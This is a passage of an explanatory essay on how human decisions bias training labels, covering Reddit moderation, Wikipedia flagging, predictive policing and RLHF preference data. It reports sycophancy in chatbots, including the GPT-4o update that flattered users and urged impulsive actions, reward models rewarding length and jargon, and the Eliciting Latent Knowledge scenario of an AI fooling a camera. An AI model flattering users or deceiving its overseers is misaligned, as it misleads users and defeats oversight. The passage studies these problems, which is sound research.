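They also read 1,238 of the comments and judged about 28% of the removed ones offensive, compared with about 20% of those still up. Removal is therefore a weak sign that a comment is offensive. One removed comment only expressed disappointment with a Halo games console, in a subreddit for Halo fans.

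A classifier trained on the English removals had an AUROC of only 0.67. To examine its errors, the researchers took 1,000 removed and 1,000 kept comments and compared its output with that of existing detectors of offensive language. The classifier and the detectors both failed to flag 477 of the removed comments. Many of these probably broke local rules or could be judged only from the surrounding conversation, which the classifier wasn't given.

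Both approaches flagged 43 of the kept comments, most of which were highly offensive. Ye and colleagues say moderators approved these comments, and suggest bias as a possible cause. But their data show only that the comments were still up, so perhaps no moderator had read them. Over 98% of English comments stay up, so if the rate of 43 in 1,000 holds for all of them, kept comments that both approaches would flag outnumber removed comments by more than two to one.

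Park and colleagues estimated directly how many violations moderators miss. They trained 97 classifiers, each on the removals from one popular subreddit, and ran all of them on random samples of comments that were still up. If at least 80 of the 97 flagged a comment, it became a candidate for human review. Paid annotators who had passed a test judged a sample of the candidates against eight norms that most large subreddits share, including those against personal attacks, bigotry and pornographic links. Three annotators read each comment.

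They confirmed only about one candidate in five, which shows that a comment can resemble what dozens of communities remove without being abusive. The rest were not necessarily all mistakes, because the researchers chose a low threshold and a comment could break a local rule without breaking any of the eight norms.

After correcting for violations that the classifiers missed, Park and colleagues estimated that 6.25% of the comments left up in 2016–17 broke at least one norm, as did 4.28% in December 2020. Moderators had removed only 4.9% of violations in the earlier period and 10.5% in the later one. In a training set made from these removals, around 90 to 95 of every 100 violations would be labeled acceptable, far more than the 64 in the invented example.

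Moderators also removed some kinds of comments much more often than others. In 2016–17 they removed 34.5% of comments with pornographic links and 26.2% of those that abused or criticised moderators, but only 4.3% of those with inflammatory political claims and 4.1% of those with misogynistic or vulgar slurs. A comment that abused or criticised moderators was about six times as likely to be labelled "violating" as one with such a slur.

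These figures depend on treating the eight norms as universal, but some subreddits explicitly allow vulgar language. The annotators also saw comments without the local context. Even if these problems caused a large error, most violations would still have gone unremoved. The differences between categories are less certain, since communities may tolerate slurs more often than pornography.

### What the classifiers pick up

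In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) examined what classifiers learned from the same 2016–17 removals. They split each training comment into two parts and trained the model to score each part separately, using the two scores together to predict removal. The trained model could score a short phrase on its own, so the researchers could list the phrases that each community's classifier associated with removal.

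One of those words was "mod", short for moderator. Kim and colleagues generated 50 comments that mentioned a mod without any criticism, and 16 of the 60 classifiers they tested marked all 50 for removal. They suggest that the artificial comments may have sounded unnatural, or that mentions of moderators are usually sarcastic. In 16% of subreddits, more than 90% of the comments in their data that contained "mod" had been removed.

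That last figure needs adjusting, because Kim and colleagues balanced the data so that half of all comments were removals, while the real share is about 5%. At the real share, a rate of 90% falls to about 32%, so most comments mentioning a mod would stay up even in a subreddit at that level. These mentions may also parallel the chest drain more closely. People often mention moderators because one has just deleted something, so the word could be a sign that someone had already intervened in the thread. Kim and colleagues did not test this.

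Other phrases reflected the rules of individual subreddits. In r/fantasyfootball, "should I use" predicted removal, apparently because the subreddit bans separate threads about a user's own team. The data didn't record which thread a comment came from, so the classifier couldn't learn the rule, only that the phrase predicted removal. In r/Games, the names of games and companies predicted removal, often because moderators had deleted criticism of the companies. Kim and colleagues warn that such models may learn spurious correlations instead of what moderators intend.

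### How a flag changes the next label

Software often selects which posts moderators see, so one classifier's output can shape the labels used to train the next. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, measured this on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. A model called ORES estimates how likely each edit is to be damaging, and an optional tool puts a coloured mark beside edits that score above certain thresholds. Reviewers then decide whether to revert (undo) the edit.

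The thresholds are arbitrary, so edits just above and just below a threshold should be almost equally damaging, and a sudden jump in reverts there is probably due to the flag. The revert rate rose from about 5.6% to 17% at the "maybe damaging" threshold and from about 25% to 47% at the "likely damaging" threshold.

The jump could mean that flags helped reviewers notice damage they would otherwise have missed, or that reviewers trusted the flags and undid harmless edits. If misplaced trust were the main cause, other users should have restored a larger share of the reverted edits. For reverted edits by people without an account, the share restored by a third person didn't clearly change at "maybe damaging" and fell slightly at "likely damaging", from 3.1% to 2.8%. This favours the first explanation, though not strongly, because a bad revert is counted only if a third person notices it.

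If that explanation is right, then of every 17 edits near the "maybe damaging" threshold that reviewers would have reverted if flagged, about 11 stayed up when they weren't flagged. A developer who trained a new model on reverts would label those 11 as good edits, and the new model could learn the old model's threshold as if it marked a real difference in damage.

Reviewers also paid attention to who had made the edit. Just below the "likely damaging" threshold, they reverted 33.5% of edits by people without an account and 15.5% of edits by registered users. Just above it, the rates were 50.2% and 44.5%. Unflagged edits by registered users were therefore more likely to enter the data as acceptable than unflagged edits by people without accounts. ORES overestimates damage by people without accounts, so their edits should if anything have been less damaging at the same score. Flags didn't always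 reduce such differences, however. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, they increased reverts much more for registered users without a profile page than for those with one.

ORES avoids part of this problem because volunteers labelled many of its training edits without seeing who had made them. But its developers assumed that edits by established users were harmless, so an author's status still affected some of the labels.

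Arrest records have the same structure, with police patrols in place of flags. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Some neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was fairly even. When the researchers ran a published algorithm from the policing software company PredPol on the police records, it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. They then added the 20% more crime they assumed extra patrols would uncover, and the algorithm predicted crime in the same places with increasing confidence. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use predictions PredPol had supplied to police. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the researchers acknowledge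 the objection that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime, and reply that they chose drugs because health surveys offer an independent comparison.

### Can a language model label everything instead?

A language model can read every post, so no post would count as acceptable just because nobody reviewed it. But the model's errors can also depend on particular features of the text. Yue and Vance (2026) tested this in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, using 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had already rated. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half its raters did.

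Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" and 51% of those that used "you" or a similar word four or more times. A single human rater, compared with the majority of the other raters, flagged 6% and 10% respectively. Haiku flagged a friendly recommendation to read an article as toxic when it contained "you", but not when it contained "they". All seven language models in the study had the same tendency.

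People say "you" more often deep in a conversation, when they are replying to each other. Toxicity appeared to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply under Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points under the crowd's. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two-thirds of the false rise. Showing Haiku the comment each reply was answering made the rise larger.

Overall agreement with human raters didn't reveal the problem. When Haiku gave scores from 0 to 100, it agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma 3 did, yet only Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with depth. The crowd can be wrong too, particularly since its raters saw each comment without the one before it, but that missing context is unlikely to explain why Haiku's output changed when a pronoun was changed.

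If a platform used such a model to choose which comments moderators see, people replying directly to each other would get more scrutiny. Removals of their comments would enter the next training set as human decisions. No study here followed this whole loop, but the Wikipedia results suggest that reviewers would act on many of the flags.

### When the moderators' decision is the right target

A good reply to much of this criticism is that a community makes its own rules and its moderators interpret them. If the moderators of r/Games think that a complaint about a company adds nothing to the discussion, an outsider can't show from the text alone that they are wrong. For a rule such as "keep it Halo", the moderators' view is probably the best available definition of a violation. Preference labels also raise the question of whether a judgement can itself be the target.

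Past removals also contain information missing from the written rules. For r/fantasyfootball, Kim and colleagues found that ChatGPT, given the subreddit's rules, scored 0.48 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed removals and false alarms. A classifier trained on the subreddit's past removals scored 0.82.

This defence covers only posts that moderators judged. In the worked count, it could justify the label on the four violations that a moderator saw and left up, but not on the 60 that nobody read. It is also weaker where moderators of the same community disagree, since the label may then record who was on duty. It doesn't carry over to another community, or to a site-wide ban on threats or harassment, where local moderators don't have the final say on what the rule means.

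## How do raters' habits get into the preference labels used to train language models?

Subreddit moderators have rules to apply, but raters have no rule for deciding which of two chatbot answers is better. For preference labels, the condition, C, is that one of the two answers is better, and the recorded label, Y, is the rater's choice. Y can differ from C when raters rely on a habit, such as picking the more agreeable answer.

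### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works like this:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on example answers, which people or other models have written. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks one.
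3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices. It gives any answer a single score.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started.

According to *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), researchers first developed RLHF for games and robotics and later applied it to text summarisation and chatbots.

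The third step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, then:

P(rater picks the first answer) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The labels don't record why a rater chose an answer, so any feature that helps predict the choices can raise the score.

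Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same labels, for example with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Raters' habits that show up in the labels can affect that training too.

### Why a shared habit is worse than carelessness

Suppose raters respond to two things: an answer's quality, q, and some feature, h, that they use as a rule of thumb, such as length. If Δq and Δh are the first answer's lead over the second in each, the formula becomes:

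P(rater picks the first answer) = σ(α·Δq + β·Δh)

The weights α and β measure how much each feature influences the choice. If β were zero, raters would judge by quality alone. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, an answer that is one unit better and equally long wins 73% of the time. An answer that is one unit worse but four units longer has a total of −1 + 2 = 1, so it also wins 73% of the time.

If raters also press the wrong button one time in ten, the probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × σ(α·Δq + β·Δh), as it did for the clerk who flipped labels at random. When two answers are close, each difference in quality or length now affects the choice a fifth less, so the estimated weights shrink to roughly 0.8 and 0.4. The reward model's scores move closer together, but a unit of quality still counts for twice as much as a unit of length. Raters' individual biases also do little harm if they point in different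 directions. If half the raters prefer long answers and the other half prefer short ones equally strongly, the two preferences roughly cancel.

Averaging over many raters doesn't remove a habit that most of them share, and more labels only make the estimate of that habit more precise. If answers typically differ by about one unit in each feature, 1,000 labels would give an estimate of β with a standard error of about 0.07. With 100,000 labels the standard error would be 0.007, but the estimate would still be close to 0.5. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that shifts in a rater's own state can be another source of bias that the reward model learns.

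The last step of RLHF can then turn a modest habit among raters into a large change in the language model's behaviour. In this example, the reward for an answer is q + 0.5h. Suppose training can raise length (h) by four units but quality (q) by only one, because longer answers are easier to write than more accurate ones. The reward then rises by 0.5 × 4 = 2 points from length and 1 × 1 = 1 point from quality, even though raters give quality twice the weight.

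If the same raters compared the new answers with the old ones, they would pick the new ones 95% of the time, because σ(3) = 0.95. If only the quality had improved, they would pick the new ones 73% of the time. Training could make answers one unit worse and still increase the reward, as long as h rose by more than two units.

### Longer answers

The early evidence was mostly about length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models and then language models on three sets of preference labels. In one set, WebGPT, which has 19,600 comparisons between answers to questions, human raters picked the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. Yet the reward model's scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. RLHF then increased the average answer from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230.

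To find out how much of the gain in reward was due to length, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained, though that estimate is shaky because few answers from before and after were similar in length. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting point, 15% remained. On technical questions, where the labels came from upvotes on a website, 53% remained, so length does not always account for most of the gain.

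In one experiment, researchers replaced the reward model with a simple formula that scored answers by how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT's questions, language models simulating human raters preferred the resulting answers to the original model's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The simulated raters may have favoured longer answers.

The 0.72 correlation between answer length and reward can arise because the reward model failed to learn what else raters cared about, even if it did not exaggerate their slight preference for longer answers. A reward model that had learned only that longer answers win 55.7% of the time would favour them no more than the raters did, but its scores would depend entirely on length, so the correlation would be close to 1. Singhal and colleagues' results support this explanation. The WebGPT reward model predicted the raters'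 choice only 61.5% of the time, only slightly better than always picking the longer answer, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually favoured the longer one.

The distinction has little effect on the language model. If length explains most of the differences between scores, training will mostly change the length of the model's responses, even if those differences are small.

### Agreeable answers

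Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five chatbots they tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether raters encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference labels from the AI company Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to describe how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a formula like the one above with 23 weights instead of two. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of the rater's choice, though truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six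 percentage points, and a change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a weight of only 0.24.

That study didn't separate cases where the user was right from those where the user was wrong, and agreeing with a correct statement isn't sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made this distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using a language model to grade how far each answer endorsed the user's claims and whether the claims were valid. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

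| Labels | Overall gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters acting as users) | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. In all three sets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. But Chatbot Arena's users clearly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral or interpersonal claims, while the Community Alignment raters slightly disfavoured them. Whether raters have this habit evidently depends on who they are and what the developer asks them to do.

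Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that people who rate answers to their own questions favour agreement more because they share the mistaken beliefs in those questions. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the data sets differ in too many other ways to test it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a reward model can learn a harmful rule from harmless labels. If most users in a data set are right, raters have good reason to prefer answers that agree with the user. Even though every rater judged correctly, the model can learn the shortcut of scoring agreement highly and apply it to users who are wrong.

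Raters can also make honest mistakes because an answer is persuasive. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a false belief to one that corrected it. In such cases h is persuasiveness, which training may improve faster than accuracy. Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which Wen and colleagues report the result given in the title.

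### When does training make sycophancy worse?

When some labels favour agreement, RLHF may make a model more sycophantic on some prompts but not on others. Shapira and colleagues analysed an idealised version of RLHF in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(k × reward), where k is the strength of the optimisation. They showed that when k is small, sycophancy on a prompt increases if answers that agree with the user's false belief have a higher average reward than answers that correct it, and decreases if the correcting answers score higher.

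Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer and k is 2, the odds rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and the model agrees 65% of the time. If agreeing answers score one point less, the odds fall by the same factor, and the rate drops to 3%. A model that almost never agrees with the mistake at first changes much less, because there are few agreeing answers to reinforce.

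The researchers then measured which case was more common. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers generated several answers to these prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased with the number of answers. On the other prompts, the same procedure reduced sycophancy.

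These reward models usually favoured answers that corrected the user. Sharma and colleagues found similarly mixed results in 2023. When they optimised answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

### What raters do and what reward models add

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model reproduces its raters' habits or strengthens them. They showed people and models the same pairs of answers and studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

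For each feature, the researchers collected 100 questions and had GPT-4o write answers. A language model rewrote each answer to add more of the feature, for example by padding it with redundant phrases. It then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten and differed as little as possible in other ways. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

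The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature's presence and the verdict was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, meaning that the reward model favoured the altered answers while people slightly disliked them.

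The average hides large differences between features:

- The reward models picked the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, but people chose lists about as often. Here the reward models had reproduced a human preference quite accurately.
- For sycophancy, the reward models' rate was close to people's and, if anything, slightly lower.
- For jargon and vagueness, the reward models chose the altered answer far more often than people did.

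The reward models' preference for jargon may have come from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, raters had picked the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. They may have been choosing answers by people or models that knew the subject, since such answers often contain technical terms. When the researchers added jargon without changing the content, people no longer preferred the answers with jargon, but the reward models still did. The reward models had learned to favor jargon because it accompanied what raters wanted.

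One objection is that the people who judged the altered pairs were not the people who labelled the training data, and might simply have had different tastes. This is less likely for length, sycophancy and vagueness, because their correlation with human choices was about the same in both sets. Some of the altered answers were crude. The paper's example of sycophancy praises the user's "insightful question" about exercise, and raters who dislike such obvious flattery might still reward a subtler kind. The human figures also come from only 100 pairs per feature. Even so, raters' habits alone do not easily explain the result for vagueness, so correcting the raters would not have been enough.

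### How firmly do raters hold their preferences?

Wu tested whether raters would notice if someone reversed their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the answer the person had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice.

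Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One had chosen a careful explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

Some of that 91% may still reflect real preferences. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, participants gave reasons that described the answer they had actually chosen, so they apparently remembered it but didn't notice the change on the page. In 21%, they defended the swapped answer using details from it, and in 35.5% the reason was too vague to match to either. The page showed only one answer, which made the swap harder to spot. The experiment suggests that many labels record weak preferences, which a habit could easily change. Consistent with this, the participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels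 on only 56.1% of pairs. The experiment doesn't show that the recorded labels are wrong, because in ordinary RLHF the rater's choice is already on record by this stage.

In a separate experiment, Wu studied how unreliable labels affect a reward model. Wu swapped the preference labels on a random share of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, then trained two kinds of reward model on the result. None of these labels came from the 50 participants.

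| Labels swapped (smaller reward model) | Fall in accuracy | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0.15 |

Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers. For the larger model, it took 33%. Accuracy changed so little that a developer who monitored it alone would hardly have noticed the problem.

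The correlation with length can grow even though random errors shrank both weights by the same proportion in the earlier calculation, because that calculation assumed enough data to estimate both weights well. Quality in a real answer consists of many subtle features, each of which takes many examples to learn, while length is a single obvious one. Errors can therefore stop the reward model from learning quality while it still learns length, so careless raters may strengthen other raters' habit of favoring longer answers.

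Wu summarises the rise in correlation between scores and length as 0.16 to 0.39, but 0.16 is an ordinary correlation and 0.39 is a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores. The ordinary correlation reaches 0.29 when 30% of the labels are swapped and falls back at 50%, where the scores are squeezed together. The rank correlation of 0.39 is also from the 50% condition, in which the labels contain no information about what raters preferred. The scores still partly followed length there, which must have come from the network, the training procedure or chance.

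Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half the labels were swapped, the chosen answers scored no better than random ones on a reward model trained on the original labels. The scores from the model trained on swapped labels kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so by that measure the selection appeared to work.

### Do AI raters have the same habits?

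Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters because models are cheaper and can follow written instructions. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three commercial models used as judges picked the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The AI judges also did worse on sycophancy than the reward models.

Written instructions don't necessarily keep raters' habits out of the labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used preferences from Google's Gemma model, which had been told to follow the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to Gemma's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight.

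Instructions can also introduce the habit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting the user, even when the user was wrong. The researchers then trained a small Llama model with rules that emphasised each of 20 values, and again with rules that emphasised its opposite. On average, models trained to emphasise the values inappropriately agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to emphasise the opposites. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 random values, the difference went in both directions.

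AI raters also change their choices under pressure. Wu had models choose between two answers, then told them that the answer they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider. Across the 13 models with valid data, the median model switched 91.4% of the time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user ratings contributing to sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday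 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users rate a single answer instead of choosing between two, but the same habit can influence their ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

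A small change in the mixture can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main signal is q − 0.3h, where h is now flattery, and the users' signal is 0.5q + h. If the users' signal makes up 20% of the mixture, the combined weight on flattery is 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.04, so training slightly discourages it. At 30%, the weight is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 1 = +0.09, so training encourages it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how adding users' feedback can make training encourage flattery, even though the feedback is useful on the whole (a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong).

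OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so it had the same weakness as a held-out test set whose labels share the training labels' errors.

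OpenAI's account is valuable because only the company could see the training, but it is the company's early assessment of its own mistake. OpenAI says that each of several changes, including those involving memory and fresher data, may have contributed to the sycophancy. It doesn't report an experiment that removed only the user ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

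### How much sycophancy do preference labels explain?

Measurements from late 2026 suggest that preference labels only partly explain sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open language models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They tested each copy for three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning correct answers, echoing users' opinions, and protecting users' self-image when giving advice.

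Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage before it, often had a much larger effect. On the test of personal advice, it raised the three models' scores by between 27 and 35 points. The largest late increase was in how often the model OLMo 3 echoed opinions, which rose by 11.7 points. That increase came from a final stage that used no raters and rewarded answers a computer could check.

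The preference data favoured sycophancy. In all three cases, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of it. But the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many examples during fine-tuning, and those were about as sycophantic on average.

The answer also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained someone's suggested answer, even models that had only learned to predict text moved towards it, and they moved further for a professor than for an unreliable source. But these models mostly kept their answers when the user objected without giving a reason. Every version with later training gave way more often, including those with only supervised fine-tuning, so preference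 labels can't be the only cause.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 commercial models on 3,298 messages designed to invite sycophancy, and the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The newest were Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. Adding a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate for every model, by an average of seven percentage points. This happened without further training, so a model's sycophancy depends on the information about the user in its prompt as well as on its training.

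These results weaken the claim that raters taught language models to flatter, but they don't rule out that raters contributed. The open models in both studies of training stages are small, and their developers may have used preference labels that reflect raters' habits less than the ratings behind the GPT-4o update did. Yang and colleagues also note that much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models, which had already been through preference training. The small models could therefore have picked up raters' habits by imitating those models' answers, before their own preference training began.

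## Is a rater's habit the same problem as a chest drain?

A reward model that favours long answers resembles a model that detects collapsed lungs from the presence of chest drains. Both learned from what someone did in response to a case, whether a doctor inserting a drain or a rater choosing an answer.

A chest drain is a trace of earlier treatment in the input, X, and a developer can in principle remove it without making the label wrong. A rater's habit, such as favoring longer answers, affects the label, Y, when the rater chooses, and it leaves no separate mark in X to remove. Length is part of the answer, so shortening an answer produces a different one, which may deserve a different label.

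The two models therefore fail on different cases. A drain detector does badly on untreated patients. There is no equivalent group of answers, because nobody has acted on any answer before the rater sees it. The reward model goes wrong on pairs where the rater's habit favors the worse answer, such as a short correct answer beside a long mistaken one. A rater's habit is therefore closer to the sepsis label, which a clinician's decision helps to define, and is not strictly treatment leakage.

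A later scan can settle whether a lung had collapsed. Some answers can be checked in a similar way, since a computer can run code and a mathematician can go through a proof. To check advice on how to apologise to a friend, a developer can only ask more people, who may share the first rater's habits. Many answers fall in between, because an expert could check them in an hour but the rater has two minutes.

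The last difference makes the rater's habit more dangerous. A detector that gives too much weight to chest drains doesn't cause anyone to have a drain, whereas RLHF trains a model to produce more of whatever the reward model wrongly rewards. The nearest medical parallel is a hospital that acts on a model's predictions and so changes its patients' outcomes, but a doctor there still decides what to do.

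### What are preference labels for?

Suppose a user asks whether a bicycle with a cracked frame is safe to ride. One answer says no in a single sentence, the other says yes in five friendly paragraphs, and the rater picks the second. Whether that label is wrong depends on what the developer wants from raters. Developers rarely make this explicit, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026).

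On one view, the label is evidence about a separate fact, here whether the bicycle is safe, and this rater was mistaken. Coyne reads a 2022 Anthropic paper on RLHF this way. Its researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, didn't select them for agreement, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. On this view, leakage is anything that influences the rater's choice without bearing on the fact, such as length or friendliness.

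On another view, the preference is itself the target, and the label is correct because the rater did prefer the friendly answer. It then matters whose preference the developer wants to capture. Raters might have the authority to decide because they represent the public, an arrangement Coyne compares to a small legislature. Or they might stand in for the developers. OpenAI's researchers took the second view in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they counted it against applicants for the rating job if the applicants agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

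If the target is the raters' own preferences, the reward model should learn their taste for long answers, and leakage is anything that affects the label without being a preference, such as tiredness or the position of an answer on the screen. If the target is the developers' preferences, the raters' taste for length is also leakage, unless the developers share it. In both cases there has to be a stable preference to record, and Wu's experiment, in which raters rarely noticed that their choice had been reversed, gives some reason to doubt that there is one.

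On a third view, the target is what the rater would prefer after reflection. A rater who learned what can happen to a cracked frame would presumably change their preference. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, sketch an ambitious version of this idea as a goal for powerful AI systems, not as a way to rate chatbots. A person says which possible version of tomorrow's self they would trust to decide, for example one who ate over one who missed a meal, so nobody today has to judge the far future. The AI predicts whom that later self would trust in turn, and so on, until a much wiser delegate judges the AI's plans. Small errors at each step could lead to the wrong delegate. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already run it when they make choices that shape who they become.

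Under this view, a habit is leakage if the rater would disown it on reflection. A rater might disown a weakness for flattery but stand by a liking for lists. This view is probably closest to what people mean when they complain that a chatbot flatters them. It is also the hardest to check, because no data set records what a rater would have chosen with more time and knowledge.

Coyne recommends splitting the rater's task into separate questions and deciding what each question's answers are for. In the bicycle example, a developer could ask a mechanic about safety and ordinary users about tone. The choice also affects quality control. Developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of good labels, which makes more sense when there is one right answer than when the raters are supposed to represent a public that disagrees. Even where there is one right answer, raters who share a habit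 will also agree with each other.

### Would a model learn the truth or what people believe?

Christiano and colleagues, writing for the Alignment Research Center, explain why a model trained on people's judgements might not learn the facts behind them. Anyone who treats labels as evidence hopes that it will.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video would look good to people. Some videos will look good because the diamond is safe, and others because the plan replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. The predictor must in some sense have information about the tampering, or it couldn't predict the video correctly.

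The obvious remedy is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using the predictor's internal calculations. The developers train it on simple situations in which people can be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's results into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

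If people answer 1,000 training questions correctly, both reporters match every label and training favours neither. If people instead make ten predictable mistakes, perhaps because they always overlook the same trick, the human simulator still matches every label while the direct translator matches 990, so training favours the simulator. Random mistakes would not have this effect, because neither reporter could predict them. If the system later finds 100 plans that fool the camera completely, the simulator will report that the diamond is safe in every one.

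The human simulator corresponds to the classifier that copies the moderators. With chest drains, a developer can expose the fault by collecting X-rays of untreated patients and asking radiologists to label them. But in the vault, the two reporters would give different answers only in cases that people label wrongly.

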